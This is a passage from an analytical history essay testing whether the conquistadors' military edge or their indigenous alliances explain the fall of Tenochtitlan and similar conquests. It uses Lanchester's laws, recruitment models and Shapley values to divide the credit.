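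Tlaxcala, by contrast, had been at war with the Mexica for decades and was unlikely to have fought for them in 1521. Without an alliance with the Spaniards, its soldiers would probably have stayed at home. This makes 553 too high an estimate of what the Spaniards would have faced without their alliances. If half of the 200,000 allies would otherwise have fought for the Mexica and half would have stayed neutral, the figure would be 442.

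### Lanchester's laws

A force ratio is hard to interpret without a rule connecting numbers to victory. The best-known rules come from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who worked them out in 1916. M. Osipov independently published similar ones in Russia a year earlier.

Suppose A attackers face B defenders. While fighting, each attacker kills or disables defenders at rate α, and each defender does the same to attackers at rate β. The attackers' edge is α/β.

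**The linear law** assumes that combat consists of duels. Each fighter can face only one opponent at a time, and everyone else waits for a turn. If k duels are under way, then:

- attackers lost per hour = βk
- defenders lost per hour = αk

Both sides fight the same number of duels, so that number cancels out, and the attackers lose β men for every α men the defenders lose. The attackers outlast the defenders if αA is greater than βB, so their edge, α/β, must exceed B/A, the plain force ratio.

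**The square law** assumes that everyone can shoot at everyone else from a distance and that they aim. Losses then depend on how many people are shooting:

- attackers lost per hour = βB
- defenders lost per hour = αA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that αA² − βB² stays constant during the battle. The attackers win if αA² is greater than βB², so their edge per soldier, α/β, must exceed (B/A)². Numbers matter more here because a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more people. Soldiers who kill four times as fast as their opponents only make up for being outnumbered two to one.

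Without the allies, the 904 Spaniards would have needed an edge of about 332 under the linear law and about 110,000 under the square law. Neither is believable for men with swords, crossbows and slow muskets. With the allies included, the coalition needed an edge of about 1.5 under the linear law and 2.2 under the square law. Analysts sometimes use an exponent of 1.5 for battles that mix the two kinds of fighting, which gives an edge of about 6,000 without the allies and 1.8 with them.

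An edge of 1.5 or 2.2 is not extraordinary. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz thought that even the most talented general in the Europe of his day would find it very difficult to beat an enemy of twice his strength. The coalition at Tenochtitlan was outnumbered by less than that, even on figures that probably exaggerate the defence, and it had cannon, horses and armed ships. So the critics are right that counting the allies removes the need for a huge edge. But the 1.5 is an average over everyone in the coalition, so it doesn't show how much the Spaniards contributed.

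### Which law fits the siege

The linear law suits fighting on causeways and in streets better. In the letter reproduced in Fitch's *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan* (2004), Cortés wrote that only 25 of the 200 Spanish foot soldiers in his causeway camp were archers or musketeers. Only the fighters at the front of a narrow road could reach an enemy with a sword, however many allies stood behind them. The rest could replace the wounded, fill canals or wait.

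The fit is imperfect because the Mexica threw missiles from rooftops and canoes, and the ships' cannon could hit people who had no way of hitting back. Still, the lack of space kept most of both armies out of the fight at any moment.

Even hand-to-hand fighting was closer to the square law in open country, because a larger army could wrap its line around a smaller one and use more of its weapons at once. This may be partly why the Spaniards did so much worse around Tlaxcala, where they had few allies with them, than on the causeways.

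A bigger problem with both laws is that they only cover losses in combat. Noticonquista (2021), a history project of the same Mexican university, compares the siege to the Castilian conquest of Seville, another city on the water, where a fleet played an important part. Cortés expected the Mexica to surrender quickly once he had cut off their food and the fresh water from Chapultepec. They held out much longer, but hunger, thirst and disease killed many of them and weakened the rest. Anyone who estimates the soldiers' advantage from the fall of the city will credit the soldiers with the effects of hunger, thirst and disease.

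In a statistical comparison of battles fought since 1600, the military analyst Robert Helmbold found that force ratios are a poor guide to who wins. The laws are useful here mainly for showing what else someone must accept if they make a claim about numbers.

### How much was one Spaniard worth?

To separate the Spaniards from their allies, assume that one ally was worth exactly one defender. This is a reasonable place to start, since they had much the same weapons and training. Let S be the number of Spaniards, N the number of allies, B the number of defenders and e the Spaniards' own edge. Under the linear law, the two sides are equally strong when

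eS + N = B, so e = (B − N)/S.

The table keeps 904 Spaniards and 300,000 defenders and changes only the number of allies.

| Allies | Where the number comes from | Edge needed per Spaniard |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | Díaz, start of the siege | 305 |
| 44,000 | An army 98% indigenous | 283 |
| 75,000 | Cortés, start of the siege | 249 |
| 89,000 | An army 99% indigenous | 233 |
| 200,000 | The worked example | 111 |
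| 300,000 | Hypothetical | 0 |

Kokotajlo puts the allies' share of the force at 98%, and HistoryNet puts it at 99% or more. With a fixed number of Spaniards, going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the number of allies, from 49 to 99 per Spaniard, and reduces the edge by 50. People could easily use either figure in a debate because the two sound almost identical.

Every 904 allies added to the count reduce the Spaniards' apparent edge by one. Kokotajlo first guessed that the edge was ten. Distinguishing that from no edge would require knowing the difference between the number of defenders and the number of allies to within about 8,000 people. The two main eyewitnesses disagree by about 50,000 on the number of allies alone, and nobody counted the defenders.

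The assumption that an ally was worth one defender matters just as much. If each of the 200,000 was worth only nine-tenths of a defender, perhaps because he was attacking a fortified position, the Spaniards' edge would rise from 111 to 133. So the uncertainty about the allies is much larger than any plausible estimate of the Spanish edge, even before considering how many defenders there were.

By Navarrete's figures, 904 Spaniards without allies would have needed an edge of 44 against 40,000 defenders. But his 100,000 attackers include about 99,000 allies, and putting them into the formula gives an edge of about −65, as if each Spaniard had been a burden equal to 65 enemy warriors. A more sensible reading is that the allies outnumbered the defenders so heavily that, if strength simply adds up, they should have been able to win by themselves. Adding up fighters leaves out the lake and the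 city's defences, which were probably worth a great deal to the Mexica, and probably also something that the Spaniards contributed.

The ratio also depends on who counts as a participant. Navarrete adds 20,000 to 30,000 porters and helpers to the attacking side, and puts the city's civilian population at 50,000 to 100,000. Including them all gives 120,000 to 130,000 people on the attacking side and 90,000 to 140,000 on the defending side, which is about even. Many of the civilians were children, so this isn't a force ratio in the usual sense. But a critic who counts porters for Cortés should also count the Mexica who carried stones and reopened canals.

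Battles in which the Spaniards had few allies give a better estimate of their edge. In the first ambush at the Tlaxcalan border, about 3,000 warriors attacked 300 Spaniards and 50 Totonacs, a ratio of nearly nine to one, and the fighting ended at dusk without a decision. Under the linear law, that suggests an edge of about nine for men on the defensive who still had plenty of ammunition. HistoryNet warns that the numbers are approximations at best. It also rejects the Spaniards' claim to have killed 20 or 25 Tlaxcalans for each man they lost, because at that rate Cortés would have won.

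Even if one accepts the boast that each Spaniard was worth 25 indigenous warriors, the 904 Spaniards would equal about 22,600 warriors. That is about a tenth of the army's strength if it had 200,000 allies, and almost half if it had Díaz's 24,000. If each Spaniard was worth nine warriors, the shares fall to 4% and 25%. So if the low estimates of allied numbers are right, the Spaniards could have been a large part of the army's fighting power, but they could not have beaten 300,000 people on their own.

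The Spaniards and the Tlaxcalans fought together, and each group was more effective with the other present. The argument so far leaves this out by simply adding their strengths. An encyclopedia article, *Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire*, quotes the historian Ross Hassig as saying that the advantage European weapons and animals gave a few hundred soldiers was "not overwhelming". It also quotes Restall, who thought the weapons helped the Spaniards survive, but not conquer, until reinforcements came. If they are right, there may be no single number for the Spaniards' advantage, which would have been modest when they fought alone and much larger when they had an army behind them to exploit what they did.

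### Cajamarca

Counting allies doesn't change the ratio at Cajamarca, where Pizarro's 168 men had few if any native fighters with them. They lost nobody, so applying the linear law mechanically would give them an infinite edge. Yet they were much the same kind of soldiers, with much the same weapons, as the men who had struggled against the Tlaxcalans thirteen years earlier.

Surprise and the capture of a ruler explain the difference. Lanchester's equations assume that both sides inflict losses from the start, but Atahualpa's attendants could hardly fight back, so β was close to zero. Counting the Inca army outside the town adds about 60 to the ratio for every 10,000 men. None of them fought, and once Pizarro had captured the emperor, he could keep them from fighting. A headcount that includes them measures the danger the Spaniards were in but has little to do with how well the Spaniards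 fought.

People disagree about why the trick worked. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one commenter cited Jared Diamond's argument that the conquistadors succeeded by doing things outside the local frame of reference, such as inviting an emperor to a meeting and kidnapping him. Another replied that the Incas understood deception and that European kings had also walked into ambushes. The second commenter thought it more plausible that the Spaniards succeeded because they had much more experience with first contacts, as Kokotajlo had suggested.

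Seizing a ruler was not reliable, either. Cortés had also seized Moctezuma, but the Mexica eventually stopped obeying their captive ruler. The value of seizing a ruler depends on how many people will wait for his orders and for how long, so it isn't equivalent to multiplying the number of soldiers by a fixed amount.

Critics can't explain Cajamarca by pointing to indigenous allies, and it supports Kokotajlo's view that cunning can sometimes replace numbers. But he can't use it to calculate an advantage for the conquistadors that would apply to other battles, and Pizarro still needed allies for the long war that followed.

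### The smallest partner

Even if the coalition ratio at Tenochtitlan was close to one, that helps explain only why the city fell, not why the smallest partner ended up ruling the country.

The illustrative figures give about 221 allied warriors for every Spaniard in the victorious army, Navarrete's give about 110, and Díaz's 24,000 allies give 27. Counting the allies therefore moves the lopsided ratio from the contest between besiegers and besieged to the relations among the besiegers. If all 200,000 allies had turned on the Spaniards when the siege ended, the Spaniards would have needed an edge of 221 to win under the linear law. Nothing in the fighting around Tlaxcala suggests that they had even a tenth of that edge.

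But the allies belonged to separate states, several of which had been enemies for generations, and a state that rebelled might have had to fight its neighbours as well as the Spaniards. If 20,000 of the 200,000 had rebelled and the rest had stayed loyal, the rebels would have outnumbered the Spaniards by 22 to 1, but the Spaniards and their remaining allies would have outnumbered the rebels by 9 to 1. Counting all the allies against the Spaniards could therefore make the Spaniards look much weaker than they would have been if only some of the allies had rebelled.

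Kokotajlo's account of conquest in the talk is mostly about this kind of politics. He described military takeover as getting people to obey, partly by winning battles and partly by being a better Schelling point than rival claimants. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. One commenter added that the Spaniards at first left most local power structures in place and ruled through existing elites, tribute and labour duties, so they would have needed fewer soldiers.

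The numbers also changed during the conquest. HistoryNet estimates that later landings increased the number of Spaniards perhaps eightfold, though only about half survived. Navarrete writes that war and epidemics killed a significant proportion of the population of the whole Valley of Mexico between 1519 and 1521, and that the war disrupted farming in Tlaxcala and other allied states. The Spaniards could replace their dead from overseas, while their allies had to recruit from a shrinking population. The Spaniards were still heavily outnumbered, and they could stay in control only as long as the allies did not combine against them.

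## Did the Spaniards create their alliances or find them ready-made?

The answer decides which ratio matters. If Spanish weapons and skill produced the alliances, then a few hundred men created the allied army, and the starting ratio fairly measures what they overcame. If the allies were already looking for help against the Mexica and would have taken it from any useful stranger, the coalition ratio is the better measure, because the Spaniards had joined a war that others were fighting. The evidence suggests some of each. Tlaxcala, the most important ally, joined and stayed when the Spaniards were doing badly, while most others joined when Cortés looked likely to win.

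### Conquest as recruitment

In his talk, Kokotajlo argued that each victory brings a conqueror allies for the next battle, and that some rivals change sides without a fight. Cortés and Pizarro gained power in a series of episodes rather than by meeting an empire's massed army at its border. By Kokotajlo's figure, 98% of Cortés's army was native by the end. On this view, subtracting the allies understates the Spaniards' strength, because their ability to win allies was part of it.

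One participant in the discussion expected a newly conquered region to tie down troops and supply few new ones. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring states as soon as he had beaten the Mexica, that Pizarro did much the same, and that Afonso used local men to police and garrison his ports. Plunder also paid for supplies and reinforcements.

Historians of the region support him on this point. Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press, notes that Tlaxcalans later fought in Spanish wars from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. *Memories of Conquest* (Matthew, 2012) studies the central Mexicans who took part in the invasion of Guatemala. Matthew writes that many Europeans of the time recognised how much Spanish expansion depended on native allies.

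The participant who had objected to measuring the Spaniards' edge with a multiplier compared conquest to an epidemic, where the outcome depends on whether the advantage passes some threshold. He made the same point about wealth, saying that the richest people are good enough to stay on top of something that can grow as large as the world economy, without being a million times cleverer or luckier than the average person.

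The mathematics of epidemics makes the idea more precise. Let R be the average number of further recruits that each recruit brings in. If R is below 1, each wave is smaller than the last, and a group of N people ends up with N/(1 − R) in total. With R at 0.9, 500 men become 5,000, whether the country has one million inhabitants or ten million. If R is above 1, the waves grow until the recruiter starts to run out of people. In the standard model, the share of the population that an epidemic eventually reaches, z, satisfies

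z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

That share is about 18% when R is 1.1, 58% when R is 1.5 and 80% when R is 2. So if R rises from just below 1 to just above it, the number of recruits can grow from a few thousand to a large fraction of a country.

This could explain how a modest edge had such a large effect. But R depends on the population as well as the germ. A disease with an R of 1.6 where everyone is susceptible has an R of 0.8 where half the people are immune, so it dies out. Similarly, the Spaniards could have been very persuasive and still have recruited few people in a country content with Mexica rule. The comparison shows that alliances can snowball, but not whether this was due to the Spaniards or to existing hostility to the Mexica.

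While arguing about smallpox, Kokotajlo predicted that a larger native population would not have made the Spaniards lose, because about half of the additional warriors would have fought for them. If the additional warriors had divided exactly in half, the gap between the armies would have stayed the same. But if they had divided like the armies in the worked example above, with 200,000 allies against 300,000 defenders, doubling both armies would have left the ratio at about 1.5 while doubling the gap that the same 904 Spaniards had to make up for. His prediction also depends on the additional people taking the same sides as their neighbours. That is plausible mainly if existing enmities determined who fought for whom, which is closer to the critics' view than to Kokotajlo's.

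Recruitment also has limits. The sceptical participant asked why nobody had ever conquered the whole world if each conquest made the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that communication and group loyalty get harder to maintain as an empire grows, and that nobody has ever acquired all the money in the world either. Another commenter estimated that large premodern empires rarely grew much beyond 60 million people, and noted that the Mongol Empire, which did, split within a generation. A limit of that size would not have prevented the conquest of central Mexico.

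### Someone else's war

The critics note that before Cortés arrived, Tlaxcala had kept the Mexica out for decades, and many other towns paid the Mexica tribute unwillingly. Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* reports his view that native people responded shrewdly to the invaders while pursuing their own political aims, so the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Restall finds some support for this in a sixteenth-century song in Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica and the Tlaxcalans. The song treats the war as a local one in which the Spaniards were peripheral.

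A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cited Restall to argue that the indigenous peoples of Mexico were separate groups that looked for allies against each other and tended to combine against whoever was strongest. The sceptical participant inferred from this, contrary to Kokotajlo's model, that conquering one area may not help an intruder conquer the next. An intruder may be able to find local support at the start of a war wherever he goes, because almost every place has somebody who wants help.

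Tlaxcala fits this second account better, because it was fighting its own enemy and had found foreigners who could help. It offered the Spaniards an alliance after several days of battle that the Spaniards had been losing. It took them in after they fled Tenochtitlan in 1520, when an ally who only wanted to be on the winning side would have finished them off. The Mexica sent envoys that summer to propose peace, and the Tlaxcalan leaders argued over the offer and turned it down. They also set limits on what they would do for Cortés, and refused, for example, to give him warriors to fight other Spaniards.

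Dominik Lukeš, who replied to Kokotajlo on the forum, went further and said the Europeans of this period didn't really conquer these places. In his view, Cortés and Pizarro destroyed two fairly new and very unpopular empires with the help of local allies. Nothing like a modern occupation followed, and most people in the region lived outside close Spanish control for a long time. Anyone who calls these men conquerors is partly accepting their own propaganda. He also thought the story looks inevitable only when read backwards from 1890, when European empires covered much of the world. In 1800, China was still a major power and Europeans in most of Africa depended on the goodwill of local rulers.

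Kokotajlo replied that by this standard Alexander didn't conquer Persia either. He proposed asking instead whether the people of a country still have a realistic chance of throwing the intruders out. In the sense that matters to him, they have lost once that chance is gone, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. He admitted that he could be wrong if nobody expelled the Spaniards because too few people wanted to.

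I think Kokotajlo has the stronger argument about the word "conquest". But his test concerns how the war ended, so it doesn't answer Lukeš's point about unpopular empires, which concerns how the war began. Someone can accept that Spain conquered Mexico and still think that most of the Spaniards' army consisted of local allies who were ready to fight when they arrived.

Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* complains that Restall's book sometimes attacks crude stereotypes that few present-day readers believe, and that earlier revisionists had done much of the work around the 1992 Columbus anniversary. These criticisms dispute the novelty of Restall's argument but don't refute it.

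In *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman extends the revisionist case well beyond Mexico. His main target, according to the Asian Review of Books, is the military revolution thesis, which holds that constant wars at home made Europeans unusually good at fighting. According to the book's description at the bookseller Boffins Books, Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries. In his account, they expanded by deferring to strong Asian and African states, benefiting from disease in the Americas, and ruling seas that land-based states cared little about. If Sharman is right, a large military edge can't have been what attracted the allies.

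Disease doesn't explain why Tlaxcala allied with the Spaniards in 1519, though, because smallpox had not yet arrived in Mexico. A reviewer at StrategyPage also thinks Sharman never properly explains the success of the British in India, where they built a large territorial empire in the eighteenth century.

### The Company's Indian armies

In the 1880s, the historian J. R. Seeley explained that success by saying that India had "rather conquered herself", and he thought it wrong to describe her as conquered by foreigners. His main evidence was that the East India Company, an English trading company, conquered most of India with armies made up largely of Indian soldiers, known as sepoys.

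| Date | Europeans | Indian soldiers | Indian soldiers per European |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | 9,000 | 45,000 | 5.0 |
| 1808 | 25,000 | 130,000 | 5.2 |
| 1857, at the time of the mutiny | 45,000 | 235,000 | 5.2 |
| Early 1880s, after the Crown took over | 65,000 | 135,000 | 2.1 |

Seeley used these figures against the idea that one Englishman was naturally worth ten or twenty Indians. The sepoys fought in the same battles and, as far as he could tell, fought about as well. So if the Company's army won against odds of ten to one, each sepoy in it was also worth ten opponents. He concluded that the advantage came mostly from discipline, military science and leadership. He quoted James Mill, an earlier historian of India, who wrote that the conquest rested on two discoveries, both made first by the French: that Indian armies were weak against European discipline, and that Europeans could easily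 teach that discipline to Indians in their service.

The East India Company's case differs from Mexico in a way that supports Kokotajlo's argument. The Tlaxcalans came with their own commanders, weapons and training, and they could leave. The Company recruited sepoys individually, paid them, drilled them and put them under its own officers. It had more control over its army than Cortés had over his, and its training gave the sepoys much of its own advantage. Leaving them out of the count would hide the Company's role in building that army.

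But Seeley also thought that these conditions existed before the British came. He described India as a geographical expression, and said that many of its states already had rulers of foreign origin. Long disorder had also left it full of professional soldiers who would serve any government that paid them. As a European equivalent, he asked his audience to imagine England invading France and hiring enough Frenchmen to complete the conquest. Seeley defended British rule, and it suited him to believe that there was no Indian nation to offend, so his troop figures are more useful than his judgments about Indian society.

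The Company's rise in Bengal began with a conspiracy, but two accounts differ on who started it. According to the National Army Museum in London, Robert Clive, the Company's commander, and the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers, secretly offered the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the commanders of the ruling nawab, Siraj-ud-Daulah. *A victory of significance*, published in The Past, instead reports that several of the nawab's principal officers asked Clive whether he could help them get rid of their unpopular ruler, and that Mir Jafar, who spoke for them, promised to keep the French out of Bengal and pay the Company £500,000. Both accounts may be true, since conspirators on each side could have been looking for the other.

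At Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 800 Europeans and 2,100 sepoys against the nawab's force of about 50,000, by the museum's figures. The nominal ratio was about 17 to 1, but Mir Jafar kept his large contingent of the nawab's army out of the fighting. Kokotajlo cited Plassey as another victory by a heavily outnumbered force, but a critic could equally call it a palace coup with British help.

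The Company's later expansion looks much more like Kokotajlo's snowball. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company*, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect land revenue in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in 1765, which funded larger armies and further wars. Seeley remarked that England needed no loans or taxes for the conquest because India paid for it.

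In the 1970s, another British historian, Ronald Robinson, turned observations like these into a general theory. *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, summarises it as the claim that indigenous collaboration was a formative and continuous part of imperialism. Local people helped to create the empires, preserve them and eventually dissolve them. Robinson wanted one theory to explain how a handful of European officials had managed whole societies and how fairly small nationalist elites later persuaded them to leave. Rule through local partners would help explain both, since European power would then last only as long as the partnerships did.

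Bührer and colleagues accept much of this but criticise Robinson for concentrating on elites and dividing people too neatly into colonisers and colonised. They also warn that cooperation and coercion often went together. When partners stopped cooperating, colonial governments usually tried to force them, so a count of local helpers may include people who had little choice. It could also be unclear who was using whom. In one of their examples, when British diplomats first went to the court of Hyderabad, in southern India, the court saw them as possible clients or, at best, auxiliaries. The ruler, the Nizam, would cooperate only if the British supplied him with troops against his Indian enemies, so a count made from Hyderabad's side would list the British as its allies.

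*The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (2010) reverses Robinson's order of explanation. It treats imperialism as a response to differences in power, which tempt somebody to exploit them whatever the motive, so the advantage comes first and the collaborators follow. In Robinson's theory, an advantage is of little use until somebody local decides to work with the stronger side. One way to choose between the two theories is to compare cases where the Spaniards had the same advantage but different partners.

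### Expeditions that found no lasting allies

Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. He lost contact with his ships, fought the Apalachee, ran short of food and tried to escape along the coast in improvised boats. Most of his men drowned, starved or died of disease. Four survivors reached Mexico in 1536, after years in which coastal peoples had held some of them as slaves. By then they had no horses and hardly any weapons, and nobody was offering them an alliance against a neighbour. Local rivalries alone therefore did not guarantee that Spaniards would find allies.

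Hernando de Soto's expedition is a better test, because he had been at Cajamarca with Pizarro. He landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and more than 200 horses, a much stronger force than Pizarro had taken to meet Atahualpa. He also used Pizarro's method, seizing the chief in town after town and holding him until the people supplied food and porters. This worked for a while, but in October 1540 the people of Mabila, in present-day Alabama, attacked him inside their town. He won the battle but lost much of his baggage and many horses. He died by the Mississippi in 1542. The expedition conquered nothing, and about half of his men eventually reached Mexico.

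De Soto did find local people who wanted to use him. In 1541 the chief of Casqui, in present-day Arkansas, joined the Spaniards with a large body of warriors to attack his enemy, the chief of Pacaha. They sacked the town, and the warriors went home with the plunder. The alliance lasted weeks at most. De Soto soon moved on in search of gold, and he had given most people along his route good reason to hate him.

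The same kind of soldiers, under de Soto, a veteran of Peru, failed in a region with plenty of feuds. This counts against explaining the conquests by Spanish advantages alone, but it doesn't show that ready-made divisions are enough. The region had no empire with a capital to capture, and so no single enemy for dozens of towns to unite against. De Soto also never stayed long enough to make a dependable ally. Kokotajlo suggests that failed expeditions of this kind simply didn't find an empire. That is true of this one, but they may have failed because they lacked an empire's resentful subjects as allies.

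Yucatán is a closer comparison to Mexico because its towns were large and densely settled. Popular Archaeology's *The Endless Conquest of Yucatán* dates the first two Spanish entries, led by Francisco de Montejo and his son of the same name, to 1527–29 and 1529–35. Both ended in withdrawal. Many of the men died in battle or of disease and hunger, and others left to look for richer and easier conquests. The Spaniards did not found Mérida, their capital there, until 1542, and resistance on the peninsula continued until around the end of the nineteenth century.

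Lukeš thought that the Maya held out better because they were more fragmented. That complicates the simple version of the critics' case, in which more division means more allies. In central Mexico, the most important division was between the Mexica and people who feared or resented them. Yucatán had many small states with different quarrels, and winning one over did little to win the next. Part of the change before the third entry was local. In 1536 Nachi Cocom, the ruler of one Maya province, massacred nobles from a rival family, the Xiu, who were crossing his land on a pilgrimage. In 1542 the Xiu joined the Spaniards, and several other provinces followed.

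Imported allies are unlikely to have made the difference. Matthew mentions that the Spaniards enslaved Nicarao people from Central America and forced them to take part in the invasions of Yucatán. But *Support by Foreign Indians in the Spanish Conquest of Yucatán* reviews recent claims that central Mexicans and other outsiders played a key role there, finds most of the evidence illusory, and concludes that their role was relatively limited. Kokotajlo's model would predict that the army Cortés had assembled in Mexico would move on to the next region. If the paper is right, that did not happen in Yucatán. It did happen in Guatemala, which suggests that the snowball effect exists but can't be relied on.

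Tlaxcala's earlier wars with the Mexica provide the opposite test, because the region was already divided but the Spaniards had not yet arrived. Tlaxcala had tens of thousands of trained warriors, a powerful motive and local knowledge, but it had not defeated the Mexica in decades of war. It struggled even to survive, because the empire surrounded it and cut off its trade in goods such as salt and cotton. Some Spaniards later reported that Moctezuma could have conquered Tlaxcala but preferred to keep it as a training ground and a source of captives. If that was true and not just a boast, Tlaxcala was even further from winning by itself.

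The test is imperfect because Tlaxcala had never had Texcoco and the lake towns on its side. Its failure shows that one ally alone was too weak, but not whether all the allies together would also have been too weak.

### Who joined, and when

The order of events in Mexico helps distinguish the two explanations, because grievances against the Mexica changed slowly while Spanish fortunes changed quickly. If grievances determined who joined, the coalition should have been fairly stable, but if Spanish success did, it should have grown after victories and shrunk after defeats.

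Apart from Tlaxcala, most of the coalition joined the Spaniards when they looked likely to win. Texcoco came over when Cortés arrived at the end of 1520 with more than 10,000 allied warriors, after a successful campaign to the east. Most of the towns on the lake waited until the brigantines controlled the water and the siege was under way. The allies left after the failed assault of 30 June 1521 and returned within weeks, which fits the same pattern, since the Mexica had done nothing in the meantime to become more or less popular.

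*The Aztec Empire*, an undergraduate history paper by Gardiner, describes how the Mexica left local governments in place and protected their trade and tribute with massive displays of force. Gardiner argues that the psychological effects of Spanish weapons and European disease were uniquely suited to undermining that kind of rule. To leave the Mexica, a tributary town only had to start doubting that they could still punish it. It did not need to like the Spaniards or think them invincible. A Spanish edge too small to win the war could have been large enough to create that doubt, and each town that left gave the next more reason to doubt.

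Older quarrels mattered even in Texcoco. Prince Ixtlilxochitl had rebelled several years before the Spaniards arrived, when Moctezuma backed one of the prince's brothers for the city's throne. Cortés gained a faction that already had a leader and some territory. But the rebellion had not brought down Moctezuma, and the rest of Texcoco joined Cortés only when there was an army outside the city.

Kokotajlo could accept nearly all of this. In the argument about disease, he wrote that the main thing had been finding local factions willing to join an outsider against the main power, and that civil wars, rebellions and ordinary rivalries often produce such factions. If he is right, evidence that the divisions already existed would show only that the Spaniards needed a common kind of luck. But finding a faction was harder than he suggests. De Soto had years to look and made only brief alliances,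 and the Montejos failed twice.

He also asked why no ambitious local ruler had instead exploited the Spaniards' feuds and won. Tlaxcala came fairly close by using the Spaniards to destroy its oldest enemy, and in 1521 its leaders could reasonably have thought that they, not the Spaniards, had won.

### Dividing the credit

When a victory needs several partners, there is no obvious way to divide the credit among them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method in 1953. He considered every possible order in which the partners could join, one at a time. In each order, exactly one partner's arrival turns a losing group into a winning one, and that partner gets the credit for that order. A partner's Shapley value is the share of orders in which it gets the credit.

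In symbols, let v(S) be 1 if a group S can win and 0 if it can't. With n partners in all, partner i receives

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves i out, and s is the number of partners in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i does.

Take three partners, the Spaniards, Tlaxcala and Texcoco, and two different assumptions about what victory required.

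| Order of joining | Who gets the credit if victory needs the Spaniards plus either ally | Who gets the credit if any two partners are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniards, Tlaxcala, Texcoco | Tlaxcala | Tlaxcala |
| Spaniards, Texcoco, Tlaxcala | Texcoco | Texcoco |
| Tlaxcala, Spaniards, Texcoco | Spaniards | Spaniards |
| Tlaxcala, Texcoco, Spaniards | Spaniards | Texcoco |
| Texcoco, Spaniards, Tlaxcala | Spaniards | Spaniards |
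| Texcoco, Tlaxcala, Spaniards | Spaniards | Tlaxcala |

If victory needed the Spaniards plus either ally, the Spaniards complete the winning group in four of the six orders in which the partners could join. They therefore get 2/3 of the credit, and Tlaxcala and Texcoco get 1/6 each. If any two partners were enough, each gets 1/3. The Spaniards were between 1% and 4% of the army, but their share of the credit is far higher under either assumption. Credit depends on how hard a partner is to replace, not on the number of soldiers, so doubling the Tlaxcalan army would leave every share the same unless it changed which groups could win.

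More allies can therefore mean more credit for the Spaniards. Suppose victory needs the Spaniards and at least k out of m equally useful allies. The Spaniards' share of the credit is then (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1). With five allies, their share is 5/6 if any one ally is enough, 1/2 if they need three, and 1/6 if they need all five. Listing more indigenous allies therefore weakens Kokotajlo's case only if those allies were necessary, and strengthens it if they were interchangeable.

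The evidence from Mexico doesn't settle which assumption is right. The weeks in July 1521 suggest that the Spaniards could not take the city without allies, and Tlaxcala's long war suggests that it could not take the city alone either. Texcoco may also have been necessary, because the fleet depended on its cooperation. If all three were necessary, each again gets 1/3, since whichever joins last completes the coalition.

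The hardest case to judge is Tlaxcala and Texcoco without the Spaniards, because they never tried it. On Navarrete's figures, the allies heavily outnumbered the defenders in 1521, so perhaps they could have won together. In that case any two partners might have been enough, and the Spaniards' share would be 1/3. But the Shapley value assumes that every group could form, and depends only on which groups would win. It doesn't count bringing together partners who would otherwise have stayed apart, which may have been the most important thing the Spaniards did.

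The Spaniards were also easier to replace than assumed in the calculation. The governor of Cuba had sent two expeditions to the Mexican coast before Cortés's, and Narváez's larger one followed in 1520. If there were two interchangeable Spanish expeditions and two interchangeable allies, and victory needed one of each, Cortés's expedition would deserve a quarter of the credit for the fall of Tenochtitlan. Each of the other three partners would also deserve a quarter, so the Spaniards together would deserve half.

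## Why did the indigenous allies join, and what did they get?

Most of the allies joined to settle quarrels that predated the Spaniards' arrival. They had seen the Spaniards fight and could judge their usefulness in a war, but they had little way of knowing what would follow a victory. Tlaxcala did better than most, keeping its own government under the Spanish Crown, although its people were still defending their privileges nearly three centuries later. Many other allies got little, and epidemics killed most of the indigenous population, whichever side they had chosen.

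### Tribute: the Totonacs

The Totonacs of Cempoala wanted to stop paying tribute to Moctezuma. Bueno Bravo writes that Moctezuma had raised tribute to fund a more centralised administration, and that famines and earthquakes early in his reign had added to the discontent. Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala* reports that the Totonac chief complained to Cortés that Mexica collectors had taken everything the country had, and that the Mexica sacrificed hundreds of Totonac children. The chief may have exaggerated because he was appealing to a possible protector, but Moctezuma's collectors were due any day.

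When Moctezuma's tribute collectors came, Cortés encouraged the Totonacs to arrest them and keep the tribute. He then secretly freed two of the prisoners and sent them to Moctezuma with a message of friendship. The Totonacs were now in open rebellion, while Cortés could pass as a friend of both sides. When Moctezuma attacked the Totonacs from a nearby garrison, they demanded Cortés's help and offered warriors and advice about Tlaxcala in return. They had approached Cortés because of a real grievance, but after his trick they could hardly do without him.

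The allies' rulers chose to join Cortés, and not all of their subjects liked the consequences. When Cortés destroyed statues of the gods in Cempoala, the commoners revolted. In *Xicotencatl*, the historian Ross Hassig takes the revolt as a sign of a serious breach between the town's elite and many of their followers.

### Security: Tlaxcala

The rulers of Tlaxcala wanted protection from the Mexica and admitted to Cortés that they were close to giving way. According to Muñoz Camargo's *Historia de Tlaxcala*, a sixteenth-century chronicle, the Mexica blockade lasted so long that the Tlaxcalans grew used to eating without salt.

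At first, though, they had good reason to think he was an enemy, because he arrived with Totonacs, who as far as they knew were still Moctezuma's tributaries. Hassig suggests that the small party of warriors the Spaniards first met was a test to see whether they would attack. The Spaniards attacked the party and rode into an ambush behind it.

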